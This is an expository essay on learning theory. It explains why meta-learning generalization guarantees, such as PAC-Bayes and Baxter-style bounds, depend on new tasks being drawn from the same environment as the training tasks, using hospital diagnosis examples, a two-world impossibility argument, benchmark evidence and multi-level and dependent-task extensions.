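# Meta-learning guarantees and tasks unlike the training tasks

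## What meta-learning guarantees say and what they assume

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning that uses data from many learning problems to shape how a system learns the next one. The earlier problems might supply a starting point for training, a set of useful features, or a preference for some predictors over others. The aim is to learn the next problem from less data. For example, a system that has learned to diagnose patients at a hundred hospitals should need fewer records from the next hospital than a system that starts from scratch.

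Meta-learning guarantees are proven upper limits on the error to expect on a new task, computed from results on the training tasks. Any such limit needs an assumption about how the new task relates to the training tasks. The usual one is that tasks are related to each other in the way that ordinary learning theory assumes examples are.

### Learning a single task

In supervised learning, a learner receives m examples, each an input paired with the correct output, such as a patient's record and the right diagnosis. The theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each is drawn from the same unknown probability distribution D and no draw affects any other. The training error is the learner's average loss on those m examples, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The true error is the expected loss on a new example from D. The goal is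 a low true error, but the learner can compute only the training error. A generalization bound limits the gap between the two.

One family of these results, the PAC-Bayes bounds, concerns learners that output a probability distribution Q over predictors and make each prediction with a predictor picked at random from Q. The learner also needs a prior, P, which is a distribution over predictors that it fixes before seeing any of the data. Pentina and Lampert, in *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* (2015), give the bound in this form. For any δ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every Q satisfies

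er(Q) ≤ êr(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/√m + (1 + 8 log(1/δ))/(8√m).

Here er(Q) is the true error and êr(Q) is the training error. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from the prior P, and it is zero when the two are equal. δ is the accepted risk of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.03. If the divergence is 5, the middle term is 0.05, and the true error exceeds the training error by at most about 0.08. If the divergence is 50, the middle term is 0.5. The bound is vacuous once the right-hand side reaches 1, the largest possible loss. The inequality holds for any prior, but it is useless if the prior is too far from the predictors that work, which is why it would help to learn a good prior from other problems.

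The proof uses independence and identical distribution, the two parts of the IID assumption, for different purposes. A general inequality first replaces an average over Q, which depends on the data, with an average over P, which does not, and adds a KL(Q‖P) term. Because the examples are independent, the remaining expression splits into a product with one factor per example, and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random quantities, bounds each factor. Markov's inequality then turns the bound on the average into a statement that holds with probability 1 − δ. Independence thus makes the sample average stay close to its expected value, and identical distribution ensures that this value is the error under D, the distribution the learner will meet in use.

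If the patients change, the predictor faces a distribution D′ instead of D, which is called distribution shift. The theorem still holds for D, but it does not bound the error under D′. The computed bound cannot be used to detect the shift, because the training error, m, δ and the divergence all stay the same.

Shift removes the guarantee, but whether performance also falls depends on the case. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found lower performance on outside data in all six studies it covered. In the worst case it describes, a network tested on a new group of older trauma patients kept about the same sensitivity (85% against 86%), but its specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70%. In another study in the review, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. In *Disease classification via interpretable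 machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test*, models trained on data from eight hospitals did slightly better at two others than in cross-validation.

### Tasks and the task environment

We can also treat each hospital in that last study as a learning problem of its own, rather than as a disturbance to a single learning problem, and ask what we can learn from many hospitals about the next one.

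*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gave this idea its standard mathematical form. In Baxter's model, a task is a probability distribution over input-output pairs. For a diagnostic system, each hospital is a task, and its distribution covers the hospital's patients, the measurements its staff take, and the correct diagnoses. These distributions differ a good deal between hospitals. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) used intensive-care records from across the United States to pick four hospitals, which are four tasks in Baxter's model. One has roughly average demographics, and the other three differ from it: one has younger patients and more African American patients, one has more Caucasian patients, and one has older patients.

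A task environment is a probability distribution over tasks, written τ here. It determines how likely each kind of hospital is to appear. The training data come from n tasks, with m examples drawn independently from each task's own distribution. The system must then perform on a new task. The task-IID assumption is that the n training tasks and the new task are all drawn independently from τ.

The modeller chooses what counts as a task, and this choice affects what a guarantee covers. In Baxter's example of medical diagnosis, each disease is a task, and many diseases predicted from the same pathology tests form one environment. A sample of tasks supports conclusions about further tasks of the same kind, such as further diseases in Baxter's example, or further hospitals if each hospital is a task.

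Baxter's learner uses the table to choose a hypothesis space, the set of predictors it will search when a new task arrives. His example is character recognition, where a preprocessing stage that undoes small rotations helps with every character and so can be built in before the next character is known. His main theorem gives values of n and m large enough to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that for every available hypothesis space, the error of the best predictor in it, averaged over the environment, is at most ε above its average training error on the observed tasks. Both numbers have to be large because the learner must see enough tasks to know the environment and enough examples of each to know the task. The constants are also large. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 130,000 tasks even when the family of hypothesis spaces has the smallest possible capacity (Baxter's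 measure of its richness). The theorem shows that this many tasks are sufficient, but not that they are necessary.

### The two-level bound

Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, extended Baxter's model to the PAC-Bayes setting, where the meta-learner learns a prior from past tasks. The single-task bound requires a prior fixed in advance, but here the prior is supposed to come from data. The meta-learner therefore fixes a hyperprior 𝒫, a distribution over priors, before any data arrive. After seeing all n training sets, it replaces 𝒫 with an updated distribution, the hyperposterior 𝒬. At a new hospital, the system draws a prior P from 𝒬, trains on that hospital's own records, and produces a distribution over predictors. Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, give the example of a prior that is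 a bell curve over the weights of a neural network, with a hyperprior that is a distribution over the curve's mean and covariance.

The proof uses three kinds of error. The empirical multi-task risk, êr(𝒬), is the average training error over the n observed hospitals. The expected multi-task risk, ẽr(𝒬), is the average true error over those same hospitals, on patients not yet seen. The transfer risk, er(𝒬), is the expected error at a new hospital drawn from τ. The goal is a low transfer risk, but the meta-learner can compute only the empirical multi-task risk. The proof relates these two through the expected multi-task risk.

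**From samples to the observed tasks.** With m examples per task, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

ẽr(𝒬) ≤ êr(𝒬) + [KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + Σᵢ KL(Qᵢ‖P)]/(n√m) + (n + 8 log(1/δ))/(8n√m).

The sum runs over the n observed tasks, Qᵢ is the distribution over predictors learned on task i, and each KL(Qᵢ‖P) is averaged over priors P drawn from 𝒬. If the divergences stay bounded, everything after the first term shrinks as m grows.

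**From the observed tasks to the environment.** Again with probability at least 1 − δ,

er(𝒬) ≤ ẽr(𝒬) + KL(𝒬‖𝒫)/√n + (1 + 8 log(1/δ))/(8√n).

This inequality has the same form as the single-task bound, with n tasks in place of m examples and distributions over priors in place of distributions over predictors. If each step fails with probability at most δ/2, adding the two inequalities gives the full bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Amit and Meir's proof applies one classical theorem twice, first to the examples within a task and then to whole tasks as if they were examples. Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning*, describe this two-step derivation, in which each step is a conventional learning problem, as the standard approach in the PAC-Bayes and information-theoretic literature.

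Only the second step uses the task-IID assumption. The first step takes the n hospitals as given and requires only that the patients within each hospital be independent draws from that hospital's distribution, so the first inequality would hold even if someone had picked the hospitals by hand. When Pentina and Lampert studied dependent tasks in 2015, they could reuse the first step unchanged.

The new hospital first enters the proof in the second step. This step treats each observed hospital, together with its records, as a single random draw, and the average over n such draws settles near its expected value. Treating that expected value as the transfer risk requires assuming that the observed hospitals and the new one come from the same distribution τ.

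Pentina and Lampert (2015) relax the independence half of the assumption but still require the tasks to share an environment. Dependent tasks could include predicting the outcomes of chess games when the same player appears in several. The bound keeps its form but converges more slowly. If 100 hospitals belonged to 25 chains of four, with dependence only inside a chain, the environment-level term would be roughly the same as for 25 independent hospitals.

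More data per task does not help with the second step. As m goes to infinity, the system learns every observed hospital perfectly and the within-task terms vanish, but the environment-level terms do not change. With 100 hospitals, a divergence of 2 between hyperposterior and hyperprior, and δ = 0.05, the environment-level part of the 2014 bound is about 0.58, however many patients each hospital contributes. The tighter version that Amit and Meir proved lowers this to about 0.23, which also does not depend on m. With a single hospital, the 2014 bound is vacuous because its environment-level part exceeds 3. If there are instead unlimited hospitals with few patients in each, the environment-level terms vanish and the within-task terms remain.

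Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, call the two sources of error within-task and environment-level uncertainty. Their bound on the average gap between meta-training loss and loss on a new task contains only the environment-level term if the meta-learner sets aside part of each task's data for testing, as several popular algorithms do.

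### What the bound promises

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training hospitals and their patients, the expected error at a new hospital drawn from τ is at most the right-hand side. This expectation averages over the choice of hospital, the records it supplies for training, the prior and predictor the system draws, and the patients the system then diagnoses. The system learns from the new hospital's records, but the guarantee is fixed before any of them arrive.

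Baxter points out that an average of this kind does not rule out very bad performance on some tasks. It does limit how common such tasks are. By Markov's inequality, if the expected error over the environment is at most 0.05, then at most one hospital in ten can have an error of 0.5 or more. If one kind of hospital makes up 1% of the environment, the system could misdiagnose every patient in those hospitals and add only 0.01 to the average. A low transfer risk is therefore much more useful to a health ministry that will install the system in hundreds of hospitals drawn from τ than to the director of one particular hospital.

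The transfer risk gives each draw from τ equal weight, so a rural clinic and a large teaching hospital count the same if they are equally likely to be drawn. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, distinguish this task-centred measure from a sample-centred one that weights tasks by their amounts of training data, and they prove bounds for both. Their bounds tighten faster than the older ones when training error is small. *Learning to Infer* (2026) likewise derives an error term that falls roughly as 1/n rather than 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks. The sampling model has not changed, though. Zakerinia and Lampert take observed and future tasks to be IID draws from one unknown environment, *Learning to Infer* treats its training tasks as independent draws from one distribution, and *Provable Data Scaling Law for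 Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) still presents Baxter's two-stage sampling as the structure a theory of meta-learning must account for.

The bound cannot be used to check the assumption before deployment. As Pentina and Lampert stress, its right-hand side consists only of observable quantities, which makes it usable as a training objective, but the environment τ is not one of them. Held-out tasks provide a partial check. In one of their 2014 experiments, the tasks were 139 London schools, and the aim was to predict pupils' exam scores. They set aside 39 schools to stand for future tasks, learned priors from the others, and repeated this 100 times. Given enough training schools, the learned priors beat a baseline that transferred nothing. But the 39 schools came from the same list as the rest, so the assumption was close to true by construction. Such a test can expose a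 prior that fits the training schools too closely, but it cannot show that the next school to adopt the system resembles a draw from the list. If that school does not, the bound gives no limit on the error.

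## Why the guarantee does not reach a task from outside the environment

Suppose a system trained on diagnostic tasks from a hundred hospitals must diagnose a disease that none of them has treated. The theory gives no guarantee for this task, even though the system has learned how to learn diagnostic problems, because the guarantee covers only tasks drawn from the same environment as the training tasks.

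1. A single-task bound limits the error under D, the distribution that produced the training examples. It sets no limit under a different distribution D′.
2. Meta-learning theory copes with some changes from D to D′ by treating both distributions as tasks that come from one environment τ.
3. Its bound limits the expected error on a further draw from τ, because the proof estimates that error from earlier draws from τ.
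4. A task from outside the environment comes from some other source τ′, and no assumption of the theory relates τ′ to τ.
5. The meta-learning bound therefore sets no limit on the error on that task, just as the single-task bound sets none under D′.

One could treat τ and τ′ as draws from a distribution over environments, but a task from outside that distribution would raise the same problem.

The proof fails at its second step, which goes from the observed tasks to the environment. The lemma that Pentina and Lampert use there allows each observed task to come from its own distribution, and it bounds the expected error averaged over those distributions. The proof then replaces this average with the transfer risk, which relies on the new task and all the observed tasks sharing one distribution. If the new task comes from τ′, the lemma still holds, but the replacement is no longer valid.

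Researchers know about this restriction. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines the field by a single distribution over tasks, and its test tasks are held back from the training pool. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also draws its training tasks from one environment, but it states that the test environment typically differs in practice and gives that environment a separate symbol.

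### A proof with two worlds

The following construction shows that no proof, however clever, can derive the conclusion from the same assumptions. The failure of one proof would not be enough to show this.

Two hypothetical worlds, A and B, differ only in the correct diagnoses for the new disease. The same environment τ produces the training tasks in both, so the hospitals, patients and records are identical. The new disease brings in the same patients with the same test results. In world A, the correct label for an input x is f(x), which is 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. In world B, it is 1 − f(x), so a reading that indicates illness in A indicates health in B.

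Let h be any predictor that the system fixes before it sees a label from the new task. The training data are the same in both worlds, so h is the same too. Let e be its error in world A, the probability that h(x) differs from f(x). With only two labels, h is right in world B exactly where it is wrong in world A, so its error in B is 1 − e. The larger of e and 1 − e is at least 1/2, so any limit on the error that holds in both worlds must be at least 1/2, which a coin flip achieves without training. Predictors that involve chance, such as those in the PAC-Bayes bounds, do no better, because the two errors add up to 1 for every predictor the system might pick, and therefore also on average. With ten possible diagnoses, a similar construction with ten worlds gives an error of at least 0.9 in one of them.

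Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves a version of this for examples instead of tasks. In that version, the two worlds disagree only on a set of inputs that never occur in the training distribution but do occur in use. This covers the more realistic case in which the new problem is partly familiar. If 30% of the new patients fall in that set, the errors on them add up to 0.3 across the two worlds, so the total error is at least 0.15 in one of them.

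Unlabelled data from the new task do not help, because the inputs are the same in both worlds. Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that this can remain true even when each input has the same correct label in the old and new populations, and some single predictor in the learner's hypothesis space does well on both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates the theorem. Under these conditions, there are still pairs of populations for which, given any learner and any sizes of labelled old sample and unlabelled new sample, some labelling gives the learner an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

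A companion theorem reaches the same conclusion after replacing the condition about a shared good predictor with the condition that the two sets of inputs look alike to the learner. The survey illustrates it with evenly spaced points on a line. The old population occupies the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the new population occupies the even-numbered points, all labeled 1, so no point has two labels. A learner that can only split the line at a threshold can hardly distinguish the two sets of inputs, but the threshold that works best on the old points is wrong on nearly all the new ones.

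One may object that world B is far-fetched. Diseases have causes in common, and a doctor would be astonished by an illness for which every sign pointed the wrong way. That may well be right, and the proof does not imply that the system will fail or that the two worlds are equally likely. But anyone who dismisses world B is using knowledge of how new diseases relate to old ones, and the task-IID assumption does not contain that knowledge. (The no-free-lunch theorems go further and average over all possible labellings, and a related construction works against predictors meant to handle every computable task.)

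### What would be enough

The construction works only if both worlds are possible and the system must make its predictions before it sees a label from the new task. A guarantee can therefore avoid this limit either through an assumption that links new tasks to old ones or through data from the new task.

The assumption linking the old and new domains can greatly change how useful the old data are. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the domains by causal models and lists the variables whose mechanisms may differ between them. If the label is not on the list, predicting in the new domain amounts to estimating a relationship from plentiful old data. If the label is on the list, the same data carry no information about how it depends on the inputs in the new domain.

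Choosing the assumption is hard. Zhao defines the goal as low error in the worst of a family of possible deployment environments. A family that is too large includes environments with arbitrary labels, which makes the goal impossible, while one that is too small may leave out the shift that matters. Many theorems about new conditions cover only families in which the tasks do not shift. For example, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) has a bound for out-of-distribution prompts in which only the inputs change, while the noise and the task distribution stay as they were in training.

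A link between the training tasks and the new task also helps only if the learner can find it. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) describes a case in which every source of training data is one of two types, and the new task is identical to one of those types. The learner has n examples from each source and none from the new task. However large n is, with enough sources the learner cannot tell which type a given source is, and this limits how fast the error of any algorithm that has only the data can fall.

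Data from the new task work differently. One label is enough to tell world A from world B, but a real system has many more than two possibilities to separate. Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning*, calculated how much data this takes at a minimum. In their setting there are J possible tasks, with parameters at least some fixed distance apart. The learner trains on M of them and then meets one of the others, from which it gets k examples. For the best possible method, the expected loss on the hardest task is at least

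L × [log₂(J − M) − kα − 1] / log₂ J.

Here L is the loss from missing the right parameters by half that fixed distance, and α is the largest KL divergence between any two of the tasks. The number of examples from each training task does not appear in the formula. Unlimited training data can identify the M tasks already seen, but J − M candidates remain, and only data from the new task can distinguish them. Suppose there are 1,024 tasks, the learner has trained on 512, and α is 0.1. With no examples from the new task, the loss is at least 0.8L. With 40 examples the lower bound falls to 0.4L, and with 80 it reaches zero and no longer constrains the loss.

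Part of the theory still applies to a task from outside the environment. The single-task bound holds for any prior that the learner fixes before seeing the task's data, and a prior learned from other tasks meets this condition wherever the new task comes from. Once the new hospital has supplied labelled records, the bound for that hospital is valid. But the hospital has no guarantee in advance that the learned prior will suit it, and therefore no guarantee that a few records will be enough.

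### An environment that includes everything

A defender of the guarantee might reply that the problem comes from defining the environment τ too narrowly. If τ covers every task that could arise, no task is outside it.

This makes the guarantee apply, but the guarantee is very weak for an unusual task. Suppose a task has probability p under τ and the average error over τ is at most ε. The task contributes p times its own error to the average, and the other contributions cannot be negative, so its own error is at most ε/p. With ε = 0.02 and p = 0.001, this bound is 20, which is vacuous. In general, the bound is informative only if p is larger than ε. Baxter used the same arithmetic, in the form of Markov's inequality, to bound how many tasks can have a large error. It gives a much weaker result when applied to a single rare task named in advance.

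More training tasks would lower ε, but bringing the limit for this task down to 0.1 would require an ε of 0.0001. Even with no training error, no divergence from the hyperprior and unlimited data on each task, Pentina and Lampert's 2014 bound needs about 1.5 billion training tasks to reach that value at δ = 0.05. A sample of that size would contain this task about 1.5 million times. Sharper bounds need far fewer tasks, but none can remove the problem entirely, because a sample of n tasks misses this one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 90% for n = 100. When that happens, two environments that differ only in how this task labels its inputs produce identical training data, and the two-world proof applies again.

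Another problem with the reply is that the training tasks must also be independent draws from the enlarged environment. Suppose none of our 100 training hospitals treats the new disease, and we enlarge τ so that hospitals treating it have probability p. If p is 0.05, the chance that none of 100 hospitals treats the disease is about 0.6%, so it is hard to believe that the training hospitals came from the enlarged environment. If p is 0.01, the chance is 37%, which is plausible, but with 100 tasks the environment-level part of the 2014 bound is at least 0.38, and dividing by 0.01 gives a limit of at least 38.

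How a new task was chosen matters, as well as how strange it looks. If the process that supplied the training tasks also picked the new one at random, the guarantee covers it in the sense that the average over such picks is low. This is true even in a continuous environment, where each individual task has probability zero and the ε/p calculation makes sense only for groups of similar tasks. If the new task is of a known but rare kind, or if someone chose it because it is unusual, the limit is ε/p for that kind, which is usually vacuous. If the environment gives the whole kind probability zero, there is no limit, however low ε is. For example, a hospital that buys the system because its staff keep seeing cases they cannot explain is not a random pick, even if the training data included a few hospitals like it.

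### Benchmarks that did not match the theory

For years, researchers tested meta-learning methods on tasks that their theory did not cover. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) examined the standard benchmarks for few-shot image classification, in which a system must learn to distinguish several classes of image, typically five, from a handful of examples of each. The benchmark miniImageNet builds its training tasks from 64 classes and its test tasks from 20 others. In some benchmarks, the test classes are also very different from the training classes. Yet many researchers assumed IID tasks in their theoretical papers and then used these benchmarks to check their analyses. Several popular methods rested on the same assumption.

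Setlur and colleagues argue that the training and test tasks are very unlikely to have come from one large environment. If the environment had few classes, random training and test tasks would almost certainly share some. If it had many, the thousand or more training tasks that these benchmarks typically use would have covered far more than 64 classes. Splitting the classes at random does not solve the problem, because a task here is a combination of classes, and only a random split of the combinations would give IID tasks. Whether the theory applies therefore depends on how a task is defined. Baxter mentions an earlier experiment that trained a distance measure on 400 Japanese characters and applied it to 2,600 others. If each character counts as a task and the 400 were a random sample, that experiment fits the theory.

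Setlur and colleagues then compared four methods on tasks that did come from a single environment. In one test, each task was to recognise one person's handwriting, with the writers split at random. In another, a pair of attributes defined a simulated shopper's taste, and each task was to pick out the shoes that shopper would like. They also tested the methods on shoppers whose attributes had not occurred in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the shoe results for five examples per class.

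| Method | Handwriting, same environment | Shoes, same environment (1,000 training tasks) | Shoes, new attributes | miniImageNet, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 94.7 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| Ridge regression | 94.7 | 85.6 | 73.5 | 77.2 |
| Support vector machine | 94.2 | 85.1 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| First-order MAML | not tested | 80.1 | 68.1 | 76.0 |

Prototypical Networks, which assign an image to the class with the nearest average in a learned feature space, came first or tied for first within a single environment, and third on miniImageNet. The support vector machine, which fits a linear classifier to learned features, did the opposite. First-order MAML, which learns a starting point for further training, came last in every test that included it. The differences are small, but researchers cared about differences of this size, and the reported gains of many new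 methods were 1.5 points or less. With only 50 training tasks, Prototypical Networks' lead over the support vector machine on shoes grew to 3.6 points.

The reversal also appeared when all the images were photographs. Setlur and colleagues tested systems trained on miniImageNet on fresh images of the 64 training classes, and the order of the methods differed from the order on new classes. Some training choices also had opposite effects on the two sets of classes. For instance, reusing the same few example images of each class throughout training improved accuracy on new classes but lowered it on the training classes.

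Without a guarantee, the methods still scored 76% to 78% on five-way tasks with new classes, where guessing gives 20%. But success on one kind of new task was a poor guide to success on another. The methods ranked in a consistent order across six tests within a single environment. They kept that order on shoes with new attributes, but the top three on miniImageNet ranked in the reverse order.

Accuracy on held-out tasks was also an unreliable way to choose which saved version of a system to keep. Researchers make this choice using a separate set of validation classes, which differ from both the training classes and the test classes. On the benchmark FC-100, the version of each method chosen by validation accuracy scored 0.7 to 1.2 points lower on the test classes than that method's best saved version. The best versions of the different methods were often less than 1.5 points apart.

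## Adding a further level: distributions over environments

One response to tasks from a new source is to train on many sources, because the system might then learn how sources differ and be better prepared for the next one. Suppose our hundred hospitals are all in one country, and the system must work in another, where hospitals use different equipment, treat different diseases and record them under different rules. If we have data from several countries, we can treat each country as an environment and look for a guarantee about the next country.

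### The three-level model

*Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (2021) defines an environment as a probability measure on probability measures, since each task is itself a distribution. We can apply the same definition once more and let ρ be a probability distribution over environments. The data then come from three stages of sampling:

1. The k environments (countries) are independent draws from ρ.
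2. In each environment, n tasks (hospitals) are independent draws from that environment's distribution τ.
3. In each task, m examples (patients) are independent draws from that task's distribution D.

The learner also gains a level. In the two-level model it starts with a hyperprior and updates it. Here it starts with a distribution Π over hyperpriors and updates it to Π′ after seeing the data from all k countries. In a new country, it draws a hyperprior from Π′, updates it on the first n hospitals there, and treats later hospitals as before. It could learn, for example, how much hospitals within a country usually differ. If they differ little in every country seen so far, a few hospitals should be enough in the next one.

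The proof needs no new idea. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) presents the environment-level step as a set of substitutions in a single-level theorem, with tasks in place of examples. For the third level we substitute again. An environment with all its datasets replaces an example, a hyperprior replaces a predictor, and the expected error on a further task from that environment replaces the loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

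er(Π′) ≤ ẽr(Π′) + KL(Π′‖Π)/√k + (1 + 8 log(1/δ))/(8√k).

Here er(Π′) is the expected error at a new hospital in a new country drawn from ρ, and ẽr(Π′) is the average expected error at new hospitals in the k observed countries. The two lower steps bound ẽr(Π′) by the training error plus terms that shrink as m and n grow. Only the step from the observed countries to a new one involves ρ. Jose and Simeone distinguish within-task and environment-level uncertainty, and this step adds a third kind, which is uncertainty about which environments exist and how common they are.

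This is an improvement because a two-level bound for one country sets no limit on the error in another. But the new bound assumes that the observed countries and the next one are independent draws from ρ, which is the task-IID assumption applied to countries instead of hospitals.

The gain is also limited. Suppose the system will meet only one hospital in the new country. If we average all the environments, weighted by ρ, we get a single broad environment, and the new hospital is a draw from it. For a single new task, the three-level model therefore covers exactly the same tasks as a two-level model with this broad environment. The third level does describe how training tasks from the same country depend on each other, and it lets the system learn from several hospitals in a new country before it reaches the target hospital.

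### Fewer independent draws at each level

Suppose we have eight countries, 200 hospitals in each, and 1,000 patients from each hospital, or 1.6 million records in total. We can use Hoeffding's inequality to see how much each level contributes. If we measure a quantity between 0 and 1 on n independent draws, and haven't tuned the learner to those draws, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its expected value. The table uses δ = 0.05.

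| What we want to know about | One independent draw | Number of draws | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | A patient | 1,000 | 0.043 |
| One country | A hospital with its records | 200 | 0.096 |
| The distribution over countries | A country with its hospitals | 8 | 0.48 |
| A distribution over worlds | A world with its countries | 1 | 1.36 |

Each unit contains many units of the level below, so higher levels have fewer independent draws. If the average error over the eight countries is 0.05, the limit for a new country is about 0.53. More patients or hospitals in the same eight countries would not lower the country-level term. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take 185 countries, nearly every country in the world. The PAC-Bayes inequality above gives a worse result. With eight countries, its last term alone is 1.10, so it is vacuous even if the learner never moves away from Π.

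Better mathematics would help only a little. Suppose we record only whether the system worked acceptably in each country, and it worked in all eight. A system that fails in 31% of the countries covered by ρ would still have about a 5% chance of eight successes in a row, so we cannot rule out a 31% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence.

The last row of the table concerns changes that affect every country at once. All 1.6 million records come from the same world in the same period, and a new virus could change what a fever indicates in all eight countries together. We would need data from many independent worlds to cover such changes by sampling. We have only one, which gives an error term of 1.36 and makes the bound vacuous.

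Splitting each country into ten regions would give 80 environments, but these would not be independent draws, because regions of one country share laws, suppliers and medical schools.

### Any finite number of levels

The two-world construction also works with three levels, for a new task from a country that is not a draw from ρ, and the argument does not depend on the number of levels. A model with L levels has one unknown distribution at the top, and all its data come from successive draws that start there. For ordinary learning the top distribution is D, for meta-learning it is τ, and for the three-level model it is ρ. Whatever L is, we can keep the top distribution the same in both worlds, which makes all the training data the same, and reverse the labels on a task from outside it. Therefore, for any finite number of levels, the sampling assumption alone gives no useful limit on the error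 for a task that does not come from the top distribution. (Philosophers know a similar regress from the problem of induction, and a prior over all computable tasks is one attempt to end it.)

An extra level can still extend the guarantee to a particular task. If the ninth country is a draw from ρ, the three-level bound covers it on average, while a bound for any one of the other eight does not. Adding a level therefore replaces one assumption with another that may be more plausible but is harder to check, because there are fewer units to check it on.

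### Dependent tasks

The first theorem in Pentina and Lampert's 2015 paper covers dependent tasks from one environment. They represent the tasks as points in a graph, connect two points if the tasks depend on each other, and divide the tasks into groups so that the tasks within each group are independent. In the simplest case, each task belongs to one group, and w is the number of groups. In the general version, a task can belong to several groups with weights that add up to 1, and w is the total weight of the groups. For n tasks, the main environment-level term shrinks as √(w/n) instead of 1/√n, so n dependent tasks are worth about n/w independent ones.

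In the chess example, two games depend on each other if they share a player. Suppose there are 1,000 games and every player takes part in 20. One player's 20 games all depend on each other, so they must go into different groups, and w is at least 20. Each game is connected to at most 38 others, 19 for each of its players, so w is at most 39 by a general result about graphs. The 1,000 games therefore count as between about 26 and 50 independent games.

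The same theorem gives the effective number of draws in the three-level model. Hospitals in the same country are dependent because they share that country. We can form 200 groups, each with one hospital from every country, so w is 200 and the 1,600 hospitals count as 1,600/200 = 8 independent draws, which is the number of countries. The bound also has an extra logarithmic term that makes it somewhat worse. With ten regions in each country, w is 10 and the 80 regions again count as eight draws.

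In their reply to reviewers, Pentina and Lampert called the IID assumption unrealistic for real-world tasks. They gave the example of speech recognition, where the people using the software at any moment are not sampled independently across time zones. Their theorem handles this kind of dependence, but not a change of environment.

### Environments that change in a consistent way

The second half of the 2015 paper drops the assumption of a fixed environment. Each task now comes from its own environment, which can depend on everything that happened before. A prior learned from old tasks may then be useless, so Pentina and Lampert have the learner choose a transfer algorithm instead. This algorithm, A, takes the data from the previous and current tasks and produces a distribution over predictors for the current one. The learner looks for an A that has worked well from each task to the next,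 then uses it to transfer from the last observed task to the new one.

Their toy example uses points in a plane, with a straight line through the origin separating positive points from negative ones. The points and the line rotate together by π/6 (30 degrees) from each task to the next. After six steps they have turned halfway round, so the side that was positive in the first task is negative in the seventh, and no fixed classifier can suit all the tasks. But a transfer algorithm can rotate the previous task's data by some angle α, add them to the current task's data, and train on both. The learner has to find a good α.

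They gave the learner 2 to 11 tasks with ten examples each and had it choose α by minimising an approximation of their bound. The average error on the next task was 14.2%, compared with 15.0% without transfer and 13.5% with the true angle of π/6, so the learner obtained about half of the possible improvement. The bound was useful here only as a training objective. It was vacuous as a guarantee because, with 11 tasks and δ = 0.05, the terms that depend on neither the data nor the choice of α alone add up to about 1.48.

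The example does show that a guarantee can extend to tasks unlike any in training. The next task has a different distribution from all the earlier ones, and the theorem still applies to it, with an error term that shrinks as 1/√(n − 1) in the number of tasks n. The link between old and new tasks comes from condition (15) in the paper. For every transfer algorithm A under consideration, there must be a single value er(A) such that

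E[erᵢ(A) | everything up to task i − 2] = er(A) for every i from 2 to n + 1.

Here erᵢ(A) is the true error on task i when A uses the data from tasks i − 1 and i. The condition means that a transfer algorithm's expected performance is the same at every point in the sequence. It holds in the rotation example because every step is the same rotation, so each pair of neighbouring tasks is a rotated copy of every other pair.

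The proof uses this condition where earlier proofs used identically distributed tasks. Neighbouring errors erᵢ and erᵢ₊₁ both involve task i, so Pentina and Lampert separate the even-numbered errors from the odd-numbered ones. Within each series, condition (15) ensures that each error has expected value er(A), given the earlier ones. The average of the observed errors therefore settles near er(A). Because the condition also covers i = n + 1, er(A) is also the expected error on the new task.

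If the picture rotated by 30 degrees for eleven tasks and then rotated the other way, the condition would fail at the last step, but the first eleven tasks would look the same as if the rotation had continued. A user could test whether a transfer algorithm's error has been stable so far, but the guarantee also depends on the step to the new task, which the user cannot check in advance. One could let the angle change according to a rule and learn that rule from longer stretches of the sequence, but then the rule would have to stay the same.

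One of the paper's reviewers called the condition "very restrictive". The reviewer thought it unlikely that every algorithm in a family would have exactly the same error on every two consecutive tasks, and suggested allowing for some drift. Pentina and Lampert replied that the errors need to be equal only in expectation. They added that research on distribution drift assumes small but otherwise arbitrary changes, whereas their setting allows large changes as long as they are consistent, so that a learner can use past experience to compensate for them. They agreed that allowing small deviations would be promising.

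The reply only partly answers the objection. Equality in expectation is much weaker than equality on every pair of tasks, but it is still exact equality, and every algorithm in the family must satisfy it. The paper's introduction gives classification tasks of increasing difficulty as an example of changing environments. As those tasks get harder, the error of most transfer algorithms would probably rise, which would violate the condition.

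A relaxed version could allow the expected error of an algorithm to change by up to Δ at each step. The average over the n observed steps could then differ from the expected error at the next step by up to nΔ/2. With 100 tasks and Δ = 0.001, that adds 0.05 to the bound. A longer history would reduce the sampling error but increase the drift term. The user would also have to know Δ for a step that has not happened yet.

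### Why extra levels help

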